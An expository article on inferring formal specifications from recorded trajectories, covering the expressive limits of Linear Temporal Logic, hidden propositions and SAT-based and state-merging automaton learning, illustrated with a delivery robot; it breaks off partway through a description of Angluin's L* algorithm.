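# Learning formal specifications from trajectories when Linear Temporal Logic cannot express them

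## Trajectories, temporal logic, and what the logic cannot say

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with precisely defined meaning, that determines whether each behaviour of a system is acceptable. Engineers use specifications to verify hardware and software, design controllers and monitor running machines. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) call writing specifications by hand tedious, error-prone and a major bottleneck. The alternative is to infer a specification from recorded behaviour by searching for a formal statement that separates acceptable examples from unacceptable ones, or that accounts for what an agent was trying to achieve.

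Most of this research infers formulas of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to propositional logic. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It is compact, people can learn to read it, and good software exists for checking systems against it. But logicians have determined exactly which properties LTL can express, and a fair number of ordinary requirements are not among them. Researchers disagree about what to infer in those cases, though they share a small set of definitions.

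### From a robot's log to a sample

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the example of a service robot that picks up and delivers objects. Suppose the robot logs its position in metres and the status of its gripper once a second. A **trajectory** is the recorded sequence of these states, together with the robot's actions if the log includes them. A short trajectory might show the robot at (1, 2) with the gripper closing, then at (3, 2) with the gripper holding, then at (5, 2) with the gripper opening.

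A **labelling function** maps each raw state to the set of propositions true in it. The two propositions here are "pickup", which is true when the gripper is closing, and "deliver", which is true when the gripper is opening within half a metre of a counter at (5, 2). The trajectory then becomes {pickup}, {}, {deliver}, and this sequence of sets is its **trace**. The trace omits everything else, including the robot's route. Any specification written over these propositions gives the same verdict on two trajectories with the same trace, so the choice of labelling function determines which differences between runs can affect the verdict.

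The robot's user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery at a later step, with no other pickup in between. The trace {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies this requirement. The one-step trace {pickup, deliver} violates it because the delivery does not come later, and {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} violates it because a second pickup comes before the delivery. These three traces form a **sample**, the finite set of traces a learner receives, here with one positive example and two negative ones. A specification is **consistent** with the sample if it accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one.

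*Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) gives a simple method that always produces a formula consistent with the data. For each positive example u and negative example v, the method writes a formula that describes u at the first position where the two differ. It joins these formulas with "and" over all the negative examples, then joins the results with "or" over all the positive ones. The final formula is useless because it only lists the differences in the data. Learners therefore usually look for the smallest consistent formula, on the grounds that small formulas are easier to read and tend to generalise better.

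All of this assumes that the log is correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) drops that assumption, because sensors fail and data go missing. It groups each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most k truth values, and lets the learner fit the formula to at least one trace from each group. With k = 1, the group for the good trace {pickup}, {deliver} contains five traces, the original and one variant for each of its four truth values. Two of the variants, {pickup}, {} and {pickup}, {pickup, deliver}, break the user's requirement, so one wrong truth value in the log can turn a good example into a bad one.

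### The operators, on infinite and finite traces

An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a trace. The simplest formula is a single proposition, which is true at each position whose set contains it. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) have their usual meanings. The basic temporal operators are next (X) and until (U). Until is used to define eventually (F φ is short for "true U φ"), which is used in turn to define always (G φ is short for "¬F¬φ"). A formula holds for a whole trace when it is true at the first position.

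| Formula | True at position i of an infinite trace when | True at position i of a finite trace with last position m when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true at i + 1 | i is smaller than m and φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j | the same, with j no later than m |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at some j ≥ i | φ is true at some j from i to m |
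| G φ (always) | φ is true at every j ≥ i | φ is true at every j from i to m |

In this notation, the robot's requirement is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). Every pickup must be followed at a later position by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The trajectory {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} violates the formula because the pickup at the first position requires "¬pickup U deliver" to hold at the second, where there is a pickup and no delivery.

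Researchers call the logic over finite traces LTLf. The choice between the two right-hand columns matters quite a lot, although they look almost alike. One difference concerns "next" at the last position of a finite trace, where no next position exists. The table gives the strong reading, on which X φ is false there. A weak next is true at the last position whatever φ is, and *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for a proof checker, keeps the two as separate operators. On an infinite trace "not next φ" and "next not φ" are equivalent, but under the strong reading they differ at the last position of a finite trace.

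On an infinite trace, G F φ is true when φ holds infinitely often, as when a patrolling robot keeps returning to its charger. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite trace the same formula is true exactly when φ holds at the last position, so the robot only needs to end up at the charger. F G φ, which on an infinite trace means that φ eventually holds for good, reduces to the same condition. Formulas with an implication between the two operators, such as G(ψ → F φ), keep a sensible meaning on finite traces.

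This matters for inference because every actual log is finite, while many systems are meant to run indefinitely. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) distinguishes operators such as F and U, which need a witness within finite time, from G, which holds unless something violates it within finite time. An hour of logging can therefore establish "the robot eventually delivers" and refute "the robot never collides", but it can neither establish nor refute "the robot returns to its charger infinitely often". Some learners still work with infinite traces by using examples that consist of a finite beginning followed by a finite loop repeated forever, as Roy and colleagues do.

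### Automata, environments and policies

Like a formula, a machine can define a set of traces. A **deterministic finite automaton** (DFA) has finitely many states, including one starting state and some accepting states. It reads a finite trace one position at a time, and its current state and the set of propositions at that position determine its next state. The DFA accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state.

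A finite automaton with three states, Due, Free and Broken, can check the property "p holds at every second step", which requires p at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on and allows anything at the steps in between. The automaton starts in Due. From Due, it moves to Free if p holds at the current step and to Broken otherwise. From Free, it returns to Due after any step. It never leaves Broken, and Due and Free are the accepting states. Infinite traces require a Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

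The usual model of an environment is a **Markov decision process** (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. If the robot drives forward on a wet floor, it might advance with probability 0.9 and slip with probability 0.1. A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions based on the current state or the history so far. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, the labelling function turns the trajectory into a trace, and a formula or an automaton determines whether the trace satisfies the specification.

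### The exact limit

A language here is a set of traces. Finite automata recognise exactly the *regular* languages, and LTLf defines exactly the *star-free* ones, which are a proper subset of the regular languages. A star-free language can be built from single steps using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator, which allows unrestricted repetition. "No collision ever" is star-free, even though it allows traces of any length, because it is the complement of "anything, then a collision, then anything", and "anything" is the complement of the empty set.

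The same boundary appears for both finite and infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi collect the classical results for finite traces, where LTLf is as expressive as first-order logic over positions and their order, and regular expressions are as expressive as a second-order logic that can also quantify over sets of positions. For infinite traces, Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, reports that LTL matches first-order logic and the star-free omega-regular languages, while Büchi automata recognise all the omega-regular languages. Some logicians had called temporal logic "expressively complete" because it matches first-order logic. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, thought the label ill-chosen and gave a very simple property that the logic cannot express, the one about every second step.

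Let w(i) be the infinite trace in which p is true at the first i positions, false at the next one, and true at every position after that. In 1981 he proved, by induction on the structure of the formula, that a formula with n next-operators has the same truth value on every w(i) with i greater than n.

1. The formula p is true on every w(i) with i at least 1.
2. If two formulas have settled to a constant value, so have their negations and their combinations with "and" and "or".
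3. Deleting the first position of w(i) leaves w(i − 1), so X f has the value on w(i) that f has on w(i − 1). Since f contains one next-operator fewer, its value has already settled there.
4. The formula f U g is true on w(i) if g is true there, or if f is true there and f U g is true on w(i − 1). While i exceeds n, the values of f and g are constant. Unrolling the rule down to w(n) therefore gives the same answer from every starting point above n.

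Eventually and always are special cases of until, so nothing remains to check. (Wolper's own "until" does not require g ever to arrive, but the rule in step 4 holds for both versions.)

The gap in w(i) falls at position i, so w(i) satisfies "p at every second step" exactly when i is odd. One of w(n + 1) and w(n + 2) therefore satisfies the property and the other violates it, yet the formula has the same value on both. This holds for every n, so no LTL formula expresses the property. For instance, p ∧ X X p checks positions 0 and 2 and is true on both w(3) and w(4), although w(4) violates the property at position 4. With two more next-operators the formula can also check position 4, but it is then still true on w(6), which violates the property at position 6. Essentially the same argument works if 2 is replaced by any larger m, and it also works on finite traces in which p is true i times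 and then false.

The property "p strictly alternates" (true, false, true, false) looks similar to "p holds at every second step", but LTL can express it as p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p). Wolper gives an equivalent formula to warn that it does not express the every-second-step property, because it rejects the trace in which p is always true. Under strict alternation, you can tell from the current value of p whether the position is even or odd. When p can take either value at the steps in between, the trace contains no such marker, and LTL cannot track parity unless somebody adds an extra, alternating proposition to the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi list an "alternating sequence" of ψ and φ among the properties outside LTLf. This is consistent with the formula above because their version allows ψ and φ to hold at the same step. If φ is simply "true", their property becomes the every-second-step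 property again, restricted to traces of even length.

Someone who has inferred a DFA can test whether an equivalent LTLf formula exists before looking for one. *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives a new proof that a language of finite traces is definable in temporal logic exactly when its syntactic semigroup is finite and aperiodic. In the smallest DFA for the language, any finite sequence of steps maps each state to the state that the sequence leads to from there. Aperiodic means that, for every sequence, this map stops changing once the sequence has been repeated enough times. In the every-second-step automaton, each p swaps Due and Free, so the map never stops changing and the language is not star-free. In the automaton for strict alternation, reading p twice in a row leads to the broken state from every state, and further repetition changes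 nothing. Automata that pass the test are also called *counter-free*.

Every finite sample has a consistent LTL formula, by the recipe above, whatever property generated the sample. A learner that searches only for formulas therefore doesn't fail on a property LTL cannot express, but the formulas it returns grow. Roy and colleagues use Wolper's theorem to show that any LTL formula separating w(2n) from w(2n + 1) has size at least 2n, even though the two traces differ by a single bit of parity. A user who collects longer and longer examples of a parity property will get longer and longer formulas with no error message, each consistent with its own sample but wrong about traces not yet seen.

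Wolper's motivating case was a program that must check a condition every n execution steps, and possibly at other steps too. The best evidence that LTL's limits matter in practice comes from chip design. Vardi, who helped Intel design a specification language in the late 1990s, reports the conclusion that LTL was not expressive enough for industrial use, since it could not express many properties that engineers already wrote in Intel's in-house language. The language that followed added regular expressions, as did PSL, the later industry standard. Intel's experience is somewhat weaker evidence about delivery robots, though, because circuits run on clocks and counting cycles comes naturally there.

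### Six ways out of LTL

Counting modulo a number is the best-understood way for a property to escape LTL, but there are others, and they have little in common.

| What the property needs | Example | Does a finite automaton over the same traces suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Modulo counting | "The robot checks its brakes at every tenth step, and may also check them at other times." | Yes |
| Matched nesting | "Every call to a subroutine has its return, and inner calls return before outer ones." | No, it takes a stack |
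| Real time and measured values | "The robot delivers within 2.5 seconds of a pickup and stays below 0.8 metres per second." | No, the traces lack the times and speeds |
| Choices left open (branching time) | "Wherever the robot is, it could still get back to its charger." | No, the property concerns what could happen as well as what does |
| Comparison between runs | "Two runs that differ only in the customer's name look the same from the corridor." | No, the property concerns runs taken together |
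| Probability | "At least 95 per cent of runs end in a delivery." | No, the property concerns how often runs occur |

Of these, only modulo counting and matched nesting fit into a single order of increasingly strong logics that starts with LTL. The star-free languages lie inside the regular ones, and the regular ones lie inside those that a machine with a stack can recognise. The stack is necessary because calls can nest to any depth, and a machine with only finitely many states cannot distinguish all of those depths.

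Problems with time and measurement begin earlier, in the labelling function. LTL measures time in steps, so if the log holds ten states per second, "within two seconds" becomes "within twenty steps", which nested next-operators can express, but clumsily. A speed limit can likewise become a proposition, "slow". But somebody has to fix the sampling rate and the threshold before learning begins, and the threshold is often what one hopes to learn. *Real-Time Logics* (Alur and Henzinger, 1990) studied the complexity and expressiveness of logics for real time. For real-valued behaviour, researchers tend to prefer Signal Temporal Logic because its formulas contain numerical constants, as *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes.

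LTL cannot express which choices are open to a robot, because a linear-time formula concerns the runs that actually happen, not the ones that are possible. De Giacomo and Vardi meet this problem when they translate planning problems into LTLf. "If the robot opens the door, the door was unlocked" is easy to translate, but "If the door is unlocked, the robot can open it" cannot be translated. Vardi records that LTL and CTL, the best-known branching-time logic, have incomparable expressive power, meaning that each can express properties the other cannot. Of the two, only CTL can express that the charger always remains within reach, and only LTL can express that on every run the robot eventually leaves the corridor for good.

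Properties that involve comparison between runs or probability cannot be checked on a single run. One run without a delivery does not refute the 95 per cent claim, and one run is not enough to tell whether another looks the same from the corridor. An automaton that checks traces one at a time cannot express these properties, however large it is, just as an automaton that counts parity cannot measure seconds. The choice of formalism therefore depends on which of these capabilities the behaviour requires.

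### Description or requirement

Suppose a learner goes through a month of the robot's logs and returns the formula G ¬corridorB, which means that the robot never enters corridor B. The formula may describe that month accurately, but whether the robot should be required to follow it may depend on whether the corridor had been closed for painting.

A "specification" can describe what a system does or state what it should do. *SpecEval* (2024), a benchmark for language models that work with code, includes both when it defines program specifications as precise statements of a program's "intended or actual behaviors". The same formula can serve either purpose, but if a new run doesn't match it, an inferred description is wrong, whereas with a requirement the system is at fault. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) compares this with science, where scientists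 revise a theory that disagrees with the world, while programmers revise a program that disagrees with its specification. It adds that people do revise specifications that are mistaken or unrealistic.

The source of the labels determines which of the two a learner produces. In Roy and Huang's set-up, a teacher who knows the intended behaviour accepts or rejects each trace. Fahim and colleagues use positive examples to show desired behaviour and negative ones to show behaviour to avoid. Both set-ups are meant to produce requirements. Neider and Roy also discuss the case where someone observes an autonomous agent and wants to explain its behaviour from positive examples only. Those examples record what the agent did, whether or not it was desired.

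Mistaking a description of past behaviour for a requirement can make a verification result look much stronger than it is. If a formula is inferred from a controller's own unlabelled runs, even a correct proof that the controller satisfies it shows only that the controller will continue to fit the pattern of its past behaviour, including its faults. For example, if the delivery robot sometimes drops an object and picks it up again, a formula that fits its logs has to permit a second pickup before delivery, which the user wanted to forbid. To get a requirement from recorded behaviour, someone has to add a judgement that the recording does not contain, either by labelling the traces or by assuming that whoever produced them was doing the job properly.

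## The case for staying with Linear Temporal Logic

Wolper's theorem concerns infinitely many traces at once, but a learner only ever receives a finite sample. Every finite sample has a consistent LTL formula unless some trace in it is both positive and negative, so the limits of the logic never leave a learner without a formula to return. Many engineers also already know LTL, which is partly why Neider and Gavran (2018) chose it in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*.

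### A formula for every finite sample

The formula comes from the first-difference method, which separates each positive example from each negative one at the first position where they differ. In the delivery robot's sample, the positive example {pickup}, {deliver} differs from the negative example {pickup, deliver} at the first position, where ¬deliver is true only of the positive one. It differs from {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} at the second position, so X deliver separates that pair. Joining the two gives ¬deliver ∧ X deliver, which is consistent with the whole sample. With more positive examples, each gets its own conjunction, which no negative example satisfies, so joining them with "or" always gives a consistent formula. (On finite traces one example can be the beginning of another. The formula then has to test where the trace ends, which ¬X true does.)

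The formula generalizes poorly to other traces. It rejects {}, {pickup}, {deliver}, where the robot does everything right but starts one step later. It accepts {pickup}, {deliver}, {pickup}, where the robot never delivers the second object. The method overfits because it uses only the positions where these recordings happen to differ.

Searching for the smallest consistent formula helps, but small formulas can also fail to capture the intended property. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A and B and a dangerous region R. In the positive example, it starts in A and then stays in B. In the negative example, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ X G B, which requires the robot to start in A and stay in B from then on. The even smaller formula A also separates the two traces,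 but neither formula mentions R. The paper's tool, ATLAS, therefore lets the user constrain the form of the formula, for instance by requiring it to mention R or to begin with "always".

None of this is really an argument against LTL, because a more expressive formalism only adds statements that fit the same sample, so its users need at least as much help choosing among them. LTL's formulas for a parity property do keep growing as the examples get longer, which counts against it, but there is a way around this problem.

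### Adding a proposition instead of changing the logic

Suppose every trace also contains a proposition q, which is true at the first position and flips at every step. The property "p holds at every second step" is then G(q → p). The table shows two traces from Wolper's proof with q added.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | true | false | true | false | true | false |
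| p in w(3) | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| p in w(4) | true | true | true | true | false | true |

The formula holds in w(3) because the gap falls where q is false, and fails in w(4) because the gap falls where q is true. The same four-symbol formula separates w(2n) from w(2n + 1) for every n, whereas a formula without q has to grow with n to separate them.

The property has a definition even when the traces do not contain q. Wolper writes it with a quantifier, which means "for some way of filling in q":

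∃q (q ∧ G(q → X ¬q) ∧ G(¬q → X q) ∧ G(q → p))

The first three parts are the formula for strict alternation applied to q, and they determine the value of q at every position. The last part relates p to q. On finite traces, both uses of X must be the weak next, because with the strong next the last position would always violate one of the two rules.

This works for every property that a finite automaton can recognise. Finkbeiner (2011), in *Automata, Games and Verification*, starts from any Büchi automaton and introduces one hidden proposition for each state, with the meaning "the automaton is now in this state". An LTL formula over the larger vocabulary then imposes four conditions:

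- The run starts in an initial state.
- At every step, the current state, the propositions true at that step and the next state match one of the automaton's transitions.
- The run is never in two states at once.
- The run visits accepting states infinitely often.

The automaton accepts a trace exactly when the trace satisfies this formula for some choice of the hidden propositions. In the other direction, *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) cites a 1987 result that LTL with quantifiers over propositions is only as expressive as Büchi automata. The omega-regular properties are therefore exactly the LTL properties with some propositions hidden. According to *On the Expressive Power of QLTL* (2007), the formulas need only the temporal operators "next" and "eventually".

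Wolper decided against quantifiers. A logic that freely mixes "for some q" and "for every q" has a nonelementary decision problem, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. But hiding propositions requires only "for some", used once at the front of the formula. Such a formula has a satisfying trace exactly when the plain LTL formula behind the quantifier has one, so testing whether a specification is satisfiable is no harder than in LTL.

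Hardware engineers have enlarged the vocabulary in much this way. *Augmenting Branching Temporal Logics with Existential Quantification over Atomic Propositions* (Kupferman, 1999) describes the "satellites" in a verification system at IBM Haifa. Satellites are small finite-state machines that engineers attach to a design to record events, such as the cycles in which a signal rises, so that the specification can refer to them. The logic there was CTL, but the difficulty was the same. Adding a satellite makes the system to be checked larger, because each state now combines a state of the design with a state of the satellite. A satellite that tracks parity would at most double the number of states.

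### How a SAT solver finds the smallest formula

The other reason to stay with LTL is the software. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a propositional formula, and modern ones can handle millions of variables. Neider and Gavran use one to check whether there is a consistent LTL formula of size n, where size is the number of distinct subformulas.

1. The learner sets out n numbered nodes for the unknown formula. Node n stands for the whole formula, and children always have smaller numbers than their parents. One group of variables records each node's label, which is a proposition or an operator, and two more groups record its left and right children. Constraints give every node exactly one label and make node 1 a proposition. For G(q → p), node 1 could be p, node 2 q, node 3 the implication and node 4 "always".
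2. For every example, another group of variables records whether the subformula at node i is true at position t. Constraints reproduce the meaning of the operators. If node i is "not", its value at t is the opposite of its child's value at t. If node i is "next", its value at t is its child's value at t + 1. Each example is a finite beginning followed by a repeating loop, so at the end of the loop "next" refers back to the loop's first position.
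3. The learner requires node n to be true at position 0 of every positive example and false at position 0 of every negative one.
4. It runs the solver with n = 1, then n = 2, and so on. The first n with a solution yields a smallest consistent formula, which the learner reads off from the labels and children. The search must end, because the first-difference formula is always there as a fallback.

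The constraints grow with the sample. Neider and Gavran generated 192 samples from common LTL patterns, each with about 5 to 500 traces, and the solver often timed out on samples of more than about 200 traces. Their second algorithm runs the solver on small subsets and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With default settings, it finished on all 192 samples, averaging 21 seconds each, but its formulas were about 1.4 times as large.

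Many other learners have followed, and six of the twelve approaches that Neider and Roy compare guarantee a formula of minimal size. Fahim and colleagues build on the same constraints to handle faulty logs. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* introduces Bolt, a tool that does not use a SAT solver. Bolt builds formulas from small to large and keeps only one from each group that behaves identically on the sample. At around size 8 the number of formulas grows too large, so Bolt stops adding temporal operators and combines the formulas it has with "and" and "or". With a limit of 60 seconds per task, it solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks. Scarlet, an earlier tool that Bolt's developers considered the state of the art on ordinary processors, solved 11,468. Nearly all of these tasks come from LTLf formulas, though, so the scores are not evidence about properties outside the logic. Even within the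 logic, Bolt solved only 22 of 46 tasks in a family about incrementing a counter.

### Choosing which traces to label

These learners work from a given sample. Roy and Huang's learner instead chooses traces itself and asks a teacher to label them. It enumerates every formula up to a size limit that agrees with the labels so far (the version space) and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. It then picks another formula from the set and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. The teacher's label for that trace eliminates one of the two, along with every other formula it contradicts. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the second one without asking the teacher. It stops when every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis.

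In the delivery example, the hypothesis at one point was G(pickup → F X deliver), which allows a second pickup before the delivery. The rival was the user's real requirement. The learner asked the teacher about the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which only the hypothesis accepts. The teacher rejected the trace, so the rival became the new hypothesis.

The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language. At the first level, the teacher picks a type of problem, such as a missing event or a wrong order. At the second, the teacher states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", and the learner uses a formal version of it to narrow the search. In the delivery example, this hint reduced the number of labelled traces from 20 to 16.

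Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, 20 over arbitrary traces and 16 in four simulated environments. When the learner compared all rival candidates, every run ended with a formula that agreed with the target on every possible trace. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed on average 6.2 more labels over arbitrary traces and 2.5 in the environments, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. The proven bound is far higher, allowing almost as many questions as there are non-equivalent candidates. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16 per cent. When the learner used incorrect hints to exclude candidates, its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

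The teacher in these experiments was a program that always labelled traces correctly, and the learner was given the size of the target to within one. Raising the size limit to 9 produced 31.4 million formulas in a single run and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

Every target was an LTLf formula within the learner's reach, which matters more for deciding whether to stay with LTL. If the teacher had "p at every second step" in mind, the refinement loop would not reveal the mismatch. Each answer is consistent with one of the two formulas being compared, so the version space never becomes empty, and the learner ends with a formula that fits all the answers. For example, a formula that checks p only at positions 0, 2 and 4 is wrong only on traces of seven steps or more. Roy and Huang add a final test on random traces, which might reveal the error. Over arbitrary traces, 60 such tests exposed all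 44 wrong formulas from runs that had compared only a few candidates, but in the environments they exposed only 3 of 135.

### Where the hidden proposition comes from

Adding q would solve the problem, but q is not in the recorded traces, so either someone has to supply it or the learner has to invent it.

If someone suspects a period of two and has a log with step numbers, the labelling function can easily mark the even steps. Circuits already have clocks, and in such cases staying with LTL is probably the right choice. But a brake check at every tenth step requires a signal with period ten, and anyone who knows to record that signal already knows a good part of the specification. Adding a signal for every period from 2 to 10 and every starting point would create 54 extra propositions and make the search much slower. These signals still would not help with "the robot makes an even number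 of pickups", because that count depends on events rather than the clock.

A learner that invents q must choose values for q on each positive example that make the formula true. It must also ensure that no choice of values makes the formula true on a negative example. Without the second condition, the learner could make q true at the start of every positive example and false at the start of every negative one, then return the formula q, which would only record the labels.

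The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give q a fixed starting value and a rule that computes its next value from its current value and the propositions at the current step. With k hidden propositions, such a rule describes a deterministic machine with up to 2^k states. In the every-second-step example, until the trace violates the property, q is true exactly when the automaton with states Due, Free and Broken is in Due. In Finkbeiner's general construction, the hidden propositions are the names of the states, so inventing them amounts to learning an automaton's memory. The learner can still present its result as G(q → p), but readers also need the rule for q, which is an automaton, to know what the formula requires.

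## The case for learning an automaton

Readers of a formula with hidden propositions need the automaton anyway, so a learner may as well search for it directly. A DFA can express every regular property, and nobody has to guess a period in advance. Each state stands for something about the past that still affects the verdict, so readers can see what the DFA keeps track of. Automata also have a theory of learning in which the examples show when a new state is necessary.

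### What a state stands for

Suppose the robot must make an even number of pickups, and let a be a step with a pickup and b a step without one. The beginnings ab and aaa both contain an odd number of pickups, so adding the same continuation to each gives two traces that are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. Two beginnings are equivalent under the **Myhill-Nerode relation** when this is true of every possible continuation, including the empty one. The beginnings a and aa are not equivalent, because one more pickup makes the first trace acceptable and the second unacceptable.

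A set of finite traces is regular exactly when this relation divides all beginnings into finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA has one state for each class. The rule about pickups has two classes, so its smallest DFA has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each regular set has only one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states.

If two examples have different prefixes but the same suffix, and their labels differ, the two prefixes must lead to different states in every DFA consistent with the examples. LTL learners have no comparable test, because a formula's wrong verdict on an example doesn't show which operator is missing.

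### Merging states

**RPNI** (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, starts with an automaton that accepts the positive examples and nothing else, then shrinks it. Guha, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, set out the steps:

1. Build a prefix tree, with one state for every beginning of a positive example. A state accepts if its beginning is itself a positive example.
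2. Go through the states from the shortest beginning to the longest, and try to merge each one with an earlier state.
3. If the merged state now has two transitions for the same letter, merge their targets as well, and continue until the automaton is deterministic again.
4. Undo the whole merge if the resulting automaton accepts a negative example. Otherwise keep it.

Suppose the positive examples are the empty trace (written ε), b, aa and aba, and the only negative example is a. The prefix tree has six states: ε, a, b, aa, ab and aba. The table leaves out attempts that repeat an earlier one.

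| Merge attempted | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a with ε | The automaton accepts a, the negative example | Undone |
| b with ε | A step without a pickup leads from ε back to ε | Kept |
| aa with ε | A second pickup leads back to ε | Kept |
| ab with ε | aba has to merge with a, so the automaton accepts a | Undone |
| ab with a | A step without a pickup leads from a back to a, and aba merges with ε | Kept |

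The two remaining states form the automaton for an even number of pickups. The four non-empty traces in this sample also fit the LTLf formula pickup → X true, which requires only that a trace starting with a pickup has a second step. No LTLf formula can classify every trace correctly, because LTLf cannot express that the number of pickups is even.

The five traces are a **characteristic sample** for RPNI and this property. RPNI returns the correct smallest DFA from them, even with any number of additional, correctly labeled traces. Every regular property has such a sample, and its size is polynomial in the number of states. Without aba, the guarantee no longer holds. The final automaton has no transition for b after an odd number of pickups, so it rejects every trace in which the robot pauses between the first and second pickups.

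RPNI's output doesn't show whether an example was missing, and the user can't check for a characteristic sample without already knowing the property. On an arbitrary sample, RPNI returns a DFA that is consistent with the sample but not necessarily the smallest, although *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) reports that it is often small in practice. The order of the merges also matters, because an early mistake constrains all later merges. A popular variant, evidence-driven state merging, scores the possible merges and performs the highest-scoring one. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes this variant as the state of the art among passive learners for DFAs.

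Learning an automaton instead of an LTL formula does not guarantee that a finite sample will identify the intended specification. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) identifies six maximal fragments of LTL over finite traces, all rather weak, in which some finite set of labelled traces always rules out every formula not equivalent to the intended one. In richer fragments, no finite sample can separate "p holds eventually" from "p holds within n steps" for every n, since n can always exceed the length of the longest example. These properties are all regular, so for the same reason a finite sample cannot single out one DFA among all DFAs.

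A characteristic sample gives a weaker guarantee, because it only has to lead one particular learner to the target. Bohn and Löding (2024), in *Constructing Deterministic Parity Automata from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that a learner can get such a guarantee by trying candidates in order of size, since the sample then only needs to rule out the earlier ones. The same argument works for LTL formulas. The advantage of DFAs is instead that RPNI has this guarantee while running in polynomial time and needing only polynomially many examples, whereas trying every candidate takes exponential time.

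### Searching for the smallest automaton

RPNI's speed comes at the price of sometimes returning an automaton larger than necessary. Finding a smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard in the worst case, but SAT solvers can often do it, in much the way they find small LTL formulas. The learner first builds a prefix tree for all the examples, with accepting states, rejecting states and "don't care" states for beginnings that have no label. It then asks the solver whether it can assign each tree state to one of n states of a DFA under two conditions:

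- No accepting tree state shares a DFA state with a rejecting one.
- If two tree states share a DFA state, so do their successors on the same letter.

As with formulas, n increases from 1 until the solver finds a solution. For the five traces about pickups, n = 1 fails because ε and a have different labels. With n = 2, only the correct automaton fits the traces. Without aba, two automata with two states would fit, and the solver would choose between them arbitrarily.

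Much of the progress has come from shrinking the solver's search space. A ten-state DFA has 362,880 copies that differ only in how the nine states after the first are numbered, and a naive encoding includes them all in the search. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) adds constraints that force a single numbering, for instance the order in which a breadth-first search reaches the states. The method also handles samples with wrong labels and can establish that no solution exists.

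In *DFAMiner*, Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) shrink the prefix tree before passing it to the solver. They do this by combining states that have the same future in the sample. On one set of highly regular traces, this reduced 20.7 million tree states to 2,533. On random samples the reduction was closer to a factor of three. They tested the tool on 100 random samples for each size N, with 50 × N traces over two letters and a limit of 20 minutes. The better of its two versions solved every sample at 12 states, 76 per cent at 14 and 4 per cent at 16.

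Automata this small can still be useful. The rule that the robot checks its brakes at every tenth step needs 11 states, ten for counting and one for failure. For larger specifications, *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) searches for several small DFAs that together classify the sample. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for predicting the verdicts of almost all randomly drawn automata, so the worst cases may be rare.

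The two-letter alphabet is a bigger worry for robots, because each letter stands for the whole set of propositions true at a step, so ten propositions give 1,024 letters. An ordinary DFA learner treats {pickup} and {pickup, slow} as unrelated and needs separate evidence about each, while an LTL formula without "slow" covers both. Symbolic automata narrow this gap by labelling transitions with conditions instead of single letters. The learner then has to infer the states and the conditions together, which *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) identifies as the main difficulty.

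### Asking a teacher

A learner that can choose its own examples avoids much of the trouble caused by missing examples. In Dana Angluin's **L\*** algorithm (1987), the learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete DFA and asks whether it is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a trace that the DFA misclassifies.

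L\* records the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a beginning, each column to a continuation, and the cell gives the verdict on the two joined together. The table also has rows for every one-letter extension of its main beginnings. Two conditions must hold before the learner can read off a DFA with one state for each distinct row:

- The table is *closed* if the row of every extension already appears among the main rows, so that every transition has somewhere to go.
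- The table is *consistent* if main beginnings with equal rows still have equal rows after any one letter, so that no transition has two different targets. (This is a different sense of "consistent" from the one used for specifications.)

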